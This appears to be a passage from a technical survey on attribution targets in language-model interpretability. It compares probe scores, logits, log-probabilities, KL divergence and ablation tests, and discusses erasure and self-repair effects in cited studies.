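Pruning uses scaled absolute values, so the length and sign of a single custom vector don't affect which features the graph keeps. A graph for "toxic" therefore contains the same features as a graph for "not toxic", but the edges into the output have opposite signs. An analyst who combines several directions also has to choose a weight for each, because a direction has no probability to use as one.

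### Tracing a concept instead of a word

Palit and colleagues' method, Concept-Targeted Attribution, uses the score of a linear probe as its target. The probe is a direction $\theta$ in the model's activations used to detect a concept. Its score at layer $\ell$ is $\theta \cdot x_\ell$, where $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at that layer. To compute $\theta$, they subtract the average activation on prompts without the concept from the average on prompts with it, then scale the result to length 1. In the graph, $\theta$ replaces the output token's vector, and the software traces and prunes features as it does for a token target.

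They trained probes for four concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using 10,000 short texts per concept. For toxicity, they compared offensive sentences with polite rewrites of the same content, and for sentiment, positive film reviews with negative ones. The reasoning probe separated questions that require combining several facts from questions about a single fact, and the truthfulness probe separated true statements from false ones.

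They also had to choose a layer. A late layer may only carry forward information that the model computed much earlier, so among the layers where the probe was close to its best accuracy, they chose the one where the average score on positive examples rose most steeply. In Gemma this was layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness.

To compare the probe's features with those from a token target, they built a probe graph and a token graph for each of 50 prompts per concept. They then removed the features found only in the probe graph, only in the token graph, or in both. The table gives the average probe score in Gemma after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the model's top next token changed.

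| Concept | Probe accuracy | Original score | Probe-only removed | Token-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90% | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 80% | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | 88% | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 88% | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

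Removing the probe-only features for toxicity cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing the top token on any prompt. Removing the token-only features changed the top token every time but left the score almost the same. A token graph would therefore have left out about 190 features that matter for the toxicity score. This is good evidence that attribution to each target explains a different part of the model's behavior.

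In Palit and colleagues' results, between 46% and 60% of the features in Gemma's probe graphs also appear in the token graphs. For every concept except sentiment, removing these shared features changed the score more than removing the probe-only ones. These findings don't support their stronger conclusion that a model represents concepts and chooses words with circuits that don't overlap.

Part of the separation may also be automatic, because a feature in a layer after the probe can't affect the probe's score, however much it affects the next token. The clearest case is truthfulness in Llama, where the probe was at layer 1 of 16 and only 55% accurate. Removing about 359 token-only features changed every top token and hardly changed the score, but most of those features are presumably in later layers. A fairer test would remove only features from layers before the probe.

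The other Llama results were mixed. Removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10 without changing any top token, as in Gemma. For sentiment, the same operation moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40, which is about five times as far from zero, although Palit and colleagues describe this as a move toward zero.

They also tested whether the shape of a probe's graph at a given layer predicts the probe's accuracy there. A regression model using 35 graph statistics, such as density, predicted accuracy in Gemma with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the test held out single layers, and graphs at neighbouring layers can share about 90% of their features, so the training data often included a near-copy of the held-out graph. When they held out a whole concept instead, the correlation stayed above 0.9 for two concepts in Gemma but ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 in Llama.

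### Does the model use the score?

A probe can show that a concept is decodable from the model's state, but not that the model uses it. The removals in Gemma lowered the toxicity score by 60% without changing the top token, so the model may use the information later in its answer or not at all.

The top token is also a coarse measure. In the running example, removing A lowers the probability of Paris from 87% to 71%, but Paris remains the top token, so this test would show no effect. A more direct way to test whether the model uses $\theta$ would be to change the state along $\theta$ itself and check whether the full answer changes in a way that fits the concept. For example, the model might become more or less likely to repeat an insult.

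Some features suggest that the probes partly detect the style of their training texts. One feature appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the graphs for simple recall. It responds to phrases such as "formal or casual", so it detects questions that offer two options, whether or not they require much reasoning. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that probes can pick up style instead of the intended concept. Their graphs show where a probe's score came from, but claiming that the probe measures the concept it is named after requires separate evidence.

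The score also has an arbitrary zero point, like a raw logit. Palit and colleagues classify a text by comparing its score with a threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. A feature that adds 10 to every text's score also raises the threshold by 10, so it doesn't help tell the classes apart, but the graph still credits it with 10. One of the most prominent features in the sentiment graphs may be an example, since it appeared for 87 of 100 prompts and was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews.

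Subtracting the feature's credit on a matching text without the concept would remove this constant part. The toxicity data already contains such pairs.

### The whole next-token distribution

An analyst may want to know what shaped the model's entire prediction, without singling out a token or a concept. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, do this for the words of a prompt. They measure the influence of the word at position $i$ as

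$$\|v^\top J_i\|, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial x}{\partial e_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the word's embedding and $J_i$ describes how small changes to it move the final state. The result is a length, so it shows how sensitive the target is to a word but not whether the word raised or lowered it. The three versions of the method differ only in $v$.

Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of one token, which makes its target a raw logit. Fisher Scope is for the whole distribution. The natural measure of change here is the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its slope at the current state is therefore zero, and a gradient would give every word zero credit. Liu and colleagues use the curvature instead. If a small change adds $\delta_s$ to the logit of each token $s$, then

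$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_s p_s \delta_s^2 - \Big(\sum_s p_s \delta_s\Big)^2\Big].$$

The bracket is the variance of the logit changes under the model's own probabilities. If every logit changes by the same amount, this variance is zero. To save computation, Fisher Scope uses only the principal Fisher direction, the direction in which a small change to the final state alters the distribution most.

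Temperature Scope targets the model's confidence. Lengthening the final state without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same number above 1, which sharpens the distribution. The method therefore uses the final state's length $\|x\|$ as its target, which makes $v$ the final state scaled to length 1.

These vectors work for features as well as words. The table shows the results for the running example, assuming the four unembedding vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The last column shows how much each component lowers the distribution's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, as estimated from the entropy's gradient.

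| Component | Variance of logit effects | Principal Fisher direction | Length of final state | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.09 | 3.8 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.45 | 1.44 | 1.4 | 0.51 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.9 | 0.08 |
| R | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.9 | −0.08 |

The principal Fisher direction is 0.72 times the Paris vector minus 0.69 times the London vector, with a weight of about −0.02 on each of the other two tokens, so it is almost the logit difference between Paris and London. Because A raises both cities, this direction captures less than 2% of A's effect on the distribution. Liu and colleagues found that using up to 256 directions improved their scores for prompt words only slightly, but in this example a second direction would be enough to recover A.

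The length target gives C the most credit. Removing C would reduce the length of the final state from 12.7 to 5.8 but leave every probability unchanged. Liu and colleagues show that explaining the length is equivalent to explaining the entropy as long as the relative sizes of the logits stay fixed, but removing C changes them. Using the gradient of the entropy itself avoids this problem and gives C no credit.

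Another difficulty is that the length of the final state is a rather indirect measure of confidence in the real models studied. These models rescale the final state to a standard size and then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, so its length can vary only because those constants differ.

The measure still did well in practice. Liu and colleagues tested six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on passages with a hard-to-guess last word and on German-to-English translation. They blanked out the 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with the most influence and recorded the fall in the correct token's log-probability. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the best Scope significantly beat the better of two standard gradient methods. However, they picked the best Scope for each combination after seeing the results, which favours the Scopes, and many margins were small. On the last-word task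 with the smallest Llama model, Fisher and Temperature Scope both scored 1.32 and Semantic Scope scored 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the better standard method and 0.26 for random choice.

Fisher and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well, given that the test measures only the correct token and neither method takes it into account. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely tokens depend on the same words that move the whole distribution. Semantic Scope may also have done worse because its raw-logit target includes the shared offset. Running the test with the gradient of the token's log-probability would show how much of the gap is due to the offset.

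Fisher Scope has a clearer advantage when there are many good continuations. When Llama-3.2 3B translated Dante's "mondo", it strongly favoured "world", so a single logit would have been a reasonable target. For a phrase with no word-for-word English equivalent, the model spread its probability over tokens that each began a different phrasing. Explaining one of those tokens would have meant choosing a phrasing arbitrarily. Fisher Scope instead traced the distribution back to the whole source phrase.

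### A whole passage

For a longer answer, the usual target is the log-probability of the whole text. A model writes one token at a time, so for a prompt $q$ and an answer $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ this is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid q, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum to score the words of a prompt, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines its task using the probability of the entire generated text. To apply this target to features, an analyst uses one vector for each position in the answer and adds up the credits.

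The answer's earlier tokens are also inputs to its later ones, so the analyst has to decide whether they can receive credit. When Nguyen explained generated tokens one at a time, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the credit on average, slightly more than the question's 25%. When the target is a whole passage, the analyst usually holds the answer fixed and credits only the prompt. To test these attributions, Nguyen recommends changing the prompt and scoring the original answer again, because a newly generated answer would be a different target.

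Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens can hide the features behind the most important part of the answer. Log-probability saturates as a token's probability nears 1, so tokens with lower probabilities dominate the gradient of the sum. Suppose an answer opens with "Well", at 30% probability, and later gives "Paris", at 99%. A style feature added 1 to the logit of "Well", and a factual feature added 5 to the logit of "Paris". Multiplying each contribution by its gradient gives credits of 0.7 and 0.05, so the style feature seems 14 times as important. But removing the factual feature's contribution would lower the answer's log-probability by 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the style feature, and would reduce the probability of "Paris" from 99% to 40%.

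Other ways of combining tokens have the opposite bias. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025), which scores worked solutions to select training data, found that stock phrases such as "Okay" and "Therefore" dominate an average over all tokens because there are so many of them. Scoring each step with only local context raised the share of mathematical and reasoning tokens by 27 percentage points, to 71%. However, these shares are sums of probabilities, so predictable tokens automatically count for more.

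Leaving some tokens out can help. In the experiment on tracing facts to training documents, Yu and colleagues counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document and left the loss unchanged, which raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 30%. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* skips punctuation and formatting only among the prompt tokens that can receive credit, so a surprising comma in the answer still counts toward the sum.

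The safest approach is to keep the credits for each answer token separate and inspect them before adding them up. This reveals features that help one part of an answer and hurt another, whose credits can cancel out in a sum. Not every tool allows this. According to *LLM Attribution Classes*, the documentation for the widely used attribution library Captum, two of the methods it supports return credits only for the full target text.

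## Testing targets by removing features

The usual check on an attribution is to remove the features it ranks highly and see whether the output changes as predicted. This check alone can't show which target is best, because the experimenter has to choose which change in the output to measure. The options are the same as for the target: a logit, a logit difference, a log-probability or the whole distribution.

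For the whole distribution, the measure is again the KL divergence, which in full is

$$\text{KL} = \sum_s p_s \log \frac{p_s}{q_s},$$

where $p_s$ is the probability of token $s$ before the removal and $q_s$ its probability afterwards. It is the average fall in log-probability over all tokens, weighted by how likely each token was to begin with.

### The example under every target

The table lists the credits from the running example, largest first. The last column shows how much removing each component's direct write changes the quantity that the target explains.

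| Target | Credits | Effect of removal on the same quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit of Paris | C 4, A 3, B 2, D and R 0 | identical |
| Demeaned logit of Paris | A and B 1.5, D 0.75, C 0, R −0.75 | identical |
| Paris minus London | B 2, all others 0 | identical |
| Paris minus "the" | A and D 3, B 2, C 0, R −3 | identical |
| Sum of the top two logits | C 8, A 6, B 2, D and R 0 | identical |
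| Log-probability of Paris | B 0.259, A 0.035, D 0.018, C 0, R −0.018 | B 0.603, A 0.202, D 0.106, C 0, R −0.006 |
| Log-odds of Paris or London | A 3, B 1.76, D 1.5, C 0, R −1.5 | A 3, D 2.36, B 1.43, C 0, R −0.64 |
| Whole distribution (variance of logit effects) | B 0.45, A 0.10, D and R 0.05, C 0 | KL: B 0.344, A 0.167, D 0.089, R 0.012, C 0 |
| Two output nodes (default graph) | A 0.34, B 0.31, D and R 0.17, C 0 | no single matching quantity |

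The columns had to match in the first five rows because those targets are linear in the components' outputs. The raw logit passes this test perfectly even though it ranks C first. A perfect score confirms that the arithmetic is correct, but it is not evidence that the target was worth explaining.

For the other targets, the credits can disagree with the effects of removing features. For the log-probability, the removal effects are larger than the credits but rank the features in the same order. For the log-odds of the two cities, the credits rank B above D, while removal reverses that order. The slope again understates the effect of D's large change to the logit of "the".

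Attributions agree less with the removal test when the test measures something other than the target. Under KL divergence, removing the feature that ranks first for the raw logit has no effect. The demeaned logit ties A with B, although removing B changes the distribution about twice as much, and the default graph puts A slightly ahead. With London as the foil, B correctly ranks first, but A gets no credit despite having the second-largest effect. Ranking the log-probability credits by size reproduces the KL order, except for a tie between D and R, because Paris has 87% of the probability and dominates the average that KL computes. For an unlikely token, the log-probability and KL rankings could disagree badly.

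An analyst who tested all these targets with KL would conclude that log-probability is a good target and the London contrast a poor one, but would judge the contrast good if the test measured the gap between Paris and London instead.

### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

In a real model, later layers respond to an ablation, so the result is no longer fixed in advance. Ameisen and colleagues used ablations to validate the scores used to choose which features stay in an attribution graph. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature and computed the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the ablation. They then compared three predictors of this divergence: the feature's activation, the weight of its direct edge to the logit, and its influence through all paths. Influence predicted it best, followed by direct edge weight and then activation.

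Let $M$ be the matrix of scaled absolute edge weights from the pruning step. An entry of $M$ is the strength of a one-step path, an entry of $M^2$ adds up all two-step paths, and so on, so the total over all paths is

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose an early feature provides 80% of the input to A and has no direct edge to the output. A has a third of the direct influence on the demeaned Paris logit, so the early feature has an influence of 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27, through A. If we looked only at direct edges, we would predict that the early feature has no effect.

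The graph's influence scores and the ablation test measure somewhat different things, because KL covers the whole distribution, while the graph explains the demeaned logits of a few likely tokens, weighted by probability. A feature that lowers thousands of implausible tokens has influence in the graph but barely changes the KL. A feature that reshuffles tokens outside the shortlist changes the KL but has little influence in the graph. Influence still predicted the ablation effects best of the measures compared, which is decent evidence for counting indirect paths. The result doesn't support the demeaned logit over other targets, because the direct edges and the influence scores both used it. Testing other targets would take little compute, since the measured ablation effects would stay the same and only the edges into the output nodes would change.

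The measure of success was a correlation between logarithms, averaged over prompts. This suits KL because, for small changes, KL grows with the square of the logit effects, and a squared relationship is still a straight line on logarithmic axes. But the measure also gives as much weight to ordering the many nearly irrelevant features correctly as to identifying the few that matter.

Ablating a feature by subtracting its write at every layer could count the same effect twice, because the features in these graphs write to several layers and a change at one layer may help produce the change at the next. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues computed the altered MLP outputs once and held them fixed up to a chosen layer. The model could respond freely only after that layer, so they repeated the test over different ranges of layers.

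A second test involved no output token, so its result applies whatever the target. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature and recorded the activations of downstream features. The graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Part of this agreement is built in because, as they point out, ablation is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features when attention patterns are frozen. The real test is therefore of effects that travel through a third feature.

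The graphs are weakest on those longer chains. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both the original model and the substitute model behind the graph, the two responses pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over the following layers. The influence score of a feature many steps from the output may therefore be unreliable, whichever target is used.

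*DifFRACT* applied a similar test to its graphs of an image generator. For each graph, it took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated each in the original model, and compared the changes in the other 29 with the graph's predictions. The predictions captured the strongest pairs well. Ablating every feature could reveal an important feature that the graph ranked low, but this test couldn't because it covered only the graph's top 30.

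### Using the target as a training loss

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares targets more directly. Its method learns a ranking of components instead of computing one from gradients. Each component has a score that starts at zero. At every training step, the method draws a number $k$ at random, keeps roughly the $k$ components with the highest scores, and sets the others to their values on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name. It then adjusts the scores so that the model does better at giving the original answer. Because $k$ keeps changing, the method produces a single ranking meant to work for circuits of every size.

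The training loss defines "better" and serves as the output target. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent the scores are, on average, a form of integrated gradients of the loss. The losses they compared were the logit difference between the original and counterfactual answers, cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the original answer), soft accuracy, and KL divergence. Soft accuracy passes the logit difference through a sigmoid, which gives the probability the original answer would have if those two tokens were the only ones.

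They scored the resulting rankings with two metrics. The first, CPR (circuit performance ratio), starts from a measure of faithfulness,

$$F(k) = \frac{d_k - d_0}{d_{\text{all}} - d_0},$$

where $d_k$ is the logit difference when the model keeps its top $k$ components. $F$ is 0 when it keeps none and 1 when it keeps all. CPR is the area under the curve of $F$ against the fraction of components kept, from 0.1% to 100%. The second metric, Compactness, replaces $F$ with the share of prompts on which the right answer still has a higher logit than the counterfactual one. It averages over a logarithmic scale of circuit sizes, so that small circuits count for more.

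The table gives the averages over ten tasks, with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components.

| Training loss | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.26 | 0.52 |
| Soft accuracy | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| KL | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that logit difference generally seems best on both metrics. On CPR, it had the highest score on all ten tasks. However, about half of its average lead over cross-entropy comes from one set of science questions, where logit difference scored 3.29 and cross-entropy scored 1.17. On Compactness, the averages don't show a clear difference between the losses.

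The benchmark favours logit difference because CPR measures the quantity that this loss increases and has no upper limit. A ranking that reproduced the full model's logit difference at every circuit size would score about 1. A score of 1.67 means that the partial model's logit difference is, on average, larger than the full model's. This is possible because some components reduce the logit difference, like the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name. Training on the logit difference puts such components at the bottom of the ranking, so most circuits exclude them.

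That is useful for an analyst who wants to know what supports the answer. For reproducing what the model does, the KL loss came closest to the ideal of 1, with an average of 0.98, but values well above and below 1 could cancel out in that average. Arora and colleagues raise this problem with CPR and also note that large circuits dominate the score. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because faithfulness has to rise to 1 by the time the circuit includes everything.

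The results for soft accuracy indicate that the extra CPR comes from raising the logit difference after the right answer is already clearly ahead. On a single prompt, soft accuracy always rises with the logit difference, but it levels off at that point. Further increases in the logit difference would add to CPR but not to Compactness, which counts only whether the right answer is ahead. Soft accuracy did as well as any loss on Compactness.

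Another of their experiments also shows that results depend on the test. Their standard method replaces the low-ranked components during training, and the benchmark does the same during testing. When they trained by replacing the high-ranked components instead, the benchmark scores fell, but that version scored best on a reversed test that replaced the top components. A fairer comparison of losses would score every ranking on every loss, as the table for the running example does on a small scale.

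### Output that later layers erase

Some errors remain whichever target the analyst picks, because direct attribution assumes that whatever a component writes to the residual stream stays there until the end. A later component can read that output and cancel it by writing its negative. The stream has limited capacity, so removing information that is no longer needed may help the model.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. To follow a component's output $b$ through the network, they measured how much of it was present in a later state $a$ with the ratio

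$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 just after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads wrote theirs. Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the opposite direction to the first-layer head, and together they remove about 91% of its output.

To check that the third-layer heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the values those heads read and changed nothing else. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. So the erasure depends on the first head's output and isn't just a separate response to the same prompt.

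Direct attribution credits the first head as if none of its output had been erased, and gives the erasing heads negative credit. Janiak and colleagues attributed the logit difference between the model's top two tokens at each position in text from the training data. The first head's credits and the erasing heads' credits were correlated at −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

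Changing the target doesn't remove the spurious credit a component gets when a later one cancels its output. If a component writes $c$ and a later one writes $-0.9c$, their credits for any target vector $v$ are $v \cdot c$ and $-0.9\,v \cdot c$. Nine tenths of the first component's credit is spurious whether $v$ represents a single logit, a logit difference or a log-probability. The total is still correct, so checking that the credits add up can't reveal the problem.

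They also built prompts on which the error could be mistaken for a real result. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors happen to align with the first head's output, then wrote a prompt for each that made it the natural next word. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct attribution credits the head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head unrelated text, its credit hardly changed. The four other heads with the highest credits on these prompts lost most of their credit when fed unrelated text.

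This shows that the head isn't using information from the cupboard sentence. A constant push toward "bottom" would give the same result, so the evidence that the head has no effect comes from the erasure. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and chose the tokens to produce the error, so their result shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, since spurious credits tend to cancel in an average, and adding activation patching, which captures indirect effects.

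Attribution graphs deal with part of the problem. The edge from a feature to the output sums every linear path between them, including paths through attention heads. If heads erase 90% of what a feature wrote, its edge already reflects that reduction. Erasure by an MLP feature appears as a separate path, which runs from the original feature to the erasing feature and then through a negative edge to the output.

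The signed graph is then right, but the influence score isn't, because it uses absolute values. Suppose feature F adds 1 to the target, an eraser that gets all its input from F subtracts 0.7, and an unrelated feature G adds 1. Removing F lowers the target by 0.3, and removing G lowers it by 1. But F's influence is $(1 + 0.7)/2.7$, or 63%, and G's is 37%. Pruning would rank F above G, although F's net effect is less than a third of G's. An analyst should add up the paths with their signs before interpreting a high influence score.

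Direct attribution can also make the opposite error, giving little or no score to components that affect the output. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied why models write the wrong sign in mathematical answers. Some late attention heads in Gemma had a direct attribution of zero, yet ablating them changed how strongly the model favoured the written sign, because they acted through later MLP layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same pattern in whole layers: early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Influence scores suit these cases better because all or nearly all of the effect is indirect.

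### When ablation misjudges a feature

Ablation isn't a neutral test either, because later components often make up for part of what a researcher removes, as the backup heads did for the name movers. This is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed a head and measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Their target was the demeaned logit, which they got by centring the logits to average zero. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

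Self-repair has been found in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. One cause is erasure, where later components cancel a head's output, so removing the head also removes the cancellation. In this case, ablation measures the head's net effect correctly, but direct attribution does not.

Another cause is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. An ablation usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains grows. If nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

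$$\Delta z = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the demeaned logit is 15, the head adds 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 and the head seems less than half as important as it was. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

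The target matters here because the first term is proportional to whatever the analyst measures. The same rescaling adds only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3, but it would subtract 2 from a raw logit of −100 (ignoring bias terms), making the head seem five times as important as it was. So a large shared offset can distort an ablation test as well as an attribution.

A newer account treats self-repair as something the model was doing all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they varied the strength of their signal in steps. The dose $\lambda$ is +1 for the normal activation, 0 for the midpoint between a true statement and its false partner, and −1 for the partner's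 activation. Within that range, the contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the signal in proportion to its strength, even in the untouched model. Ablation weakens this opposition, which can look like repair. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in their audit, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The interventions differ, though, and swapping in a partner's activation may not shorten the residual stream as deletion does.

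Their formula also shows how arbitrary "removal" can be. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of −2, well past the false statement's own value. Setting it to 0 on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal for "false". Replacing an activation with an average or with its value on a random prompt has a similar problem, because the dose depends on the data and differs from pair to pair. The evidence for the straight line covers one task, plus the two-names circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed it. But the point about doses is arithmetic and applies wherever prompts come in matched pairs.

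Attribution methods can disagree even when they share a target. Arora and colleagues compared rankings of the heads in the two-names circuit from different methods, all using the logit difference as the target. Head 6 in layer 9, one of the three name movers, ranked high under their own method and AttnLRP, but near the bottom when they replaced each head individually. Backup heads that take over when a name mover is missing could explain the low ranking, but Arora and colleagues didn't test this.

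Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component is when the model fully compensates for its removal, since the component could be either irrelevant or important but compensated for. They think this does limited harm when deciding which components belong in a circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate seldom drops one of them from the list, although borderline components may be included or left out. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or freezing the normalization factor during the test. Running each ablation with the factor frozen and again with it free would show how much of the result comes from rescaling.
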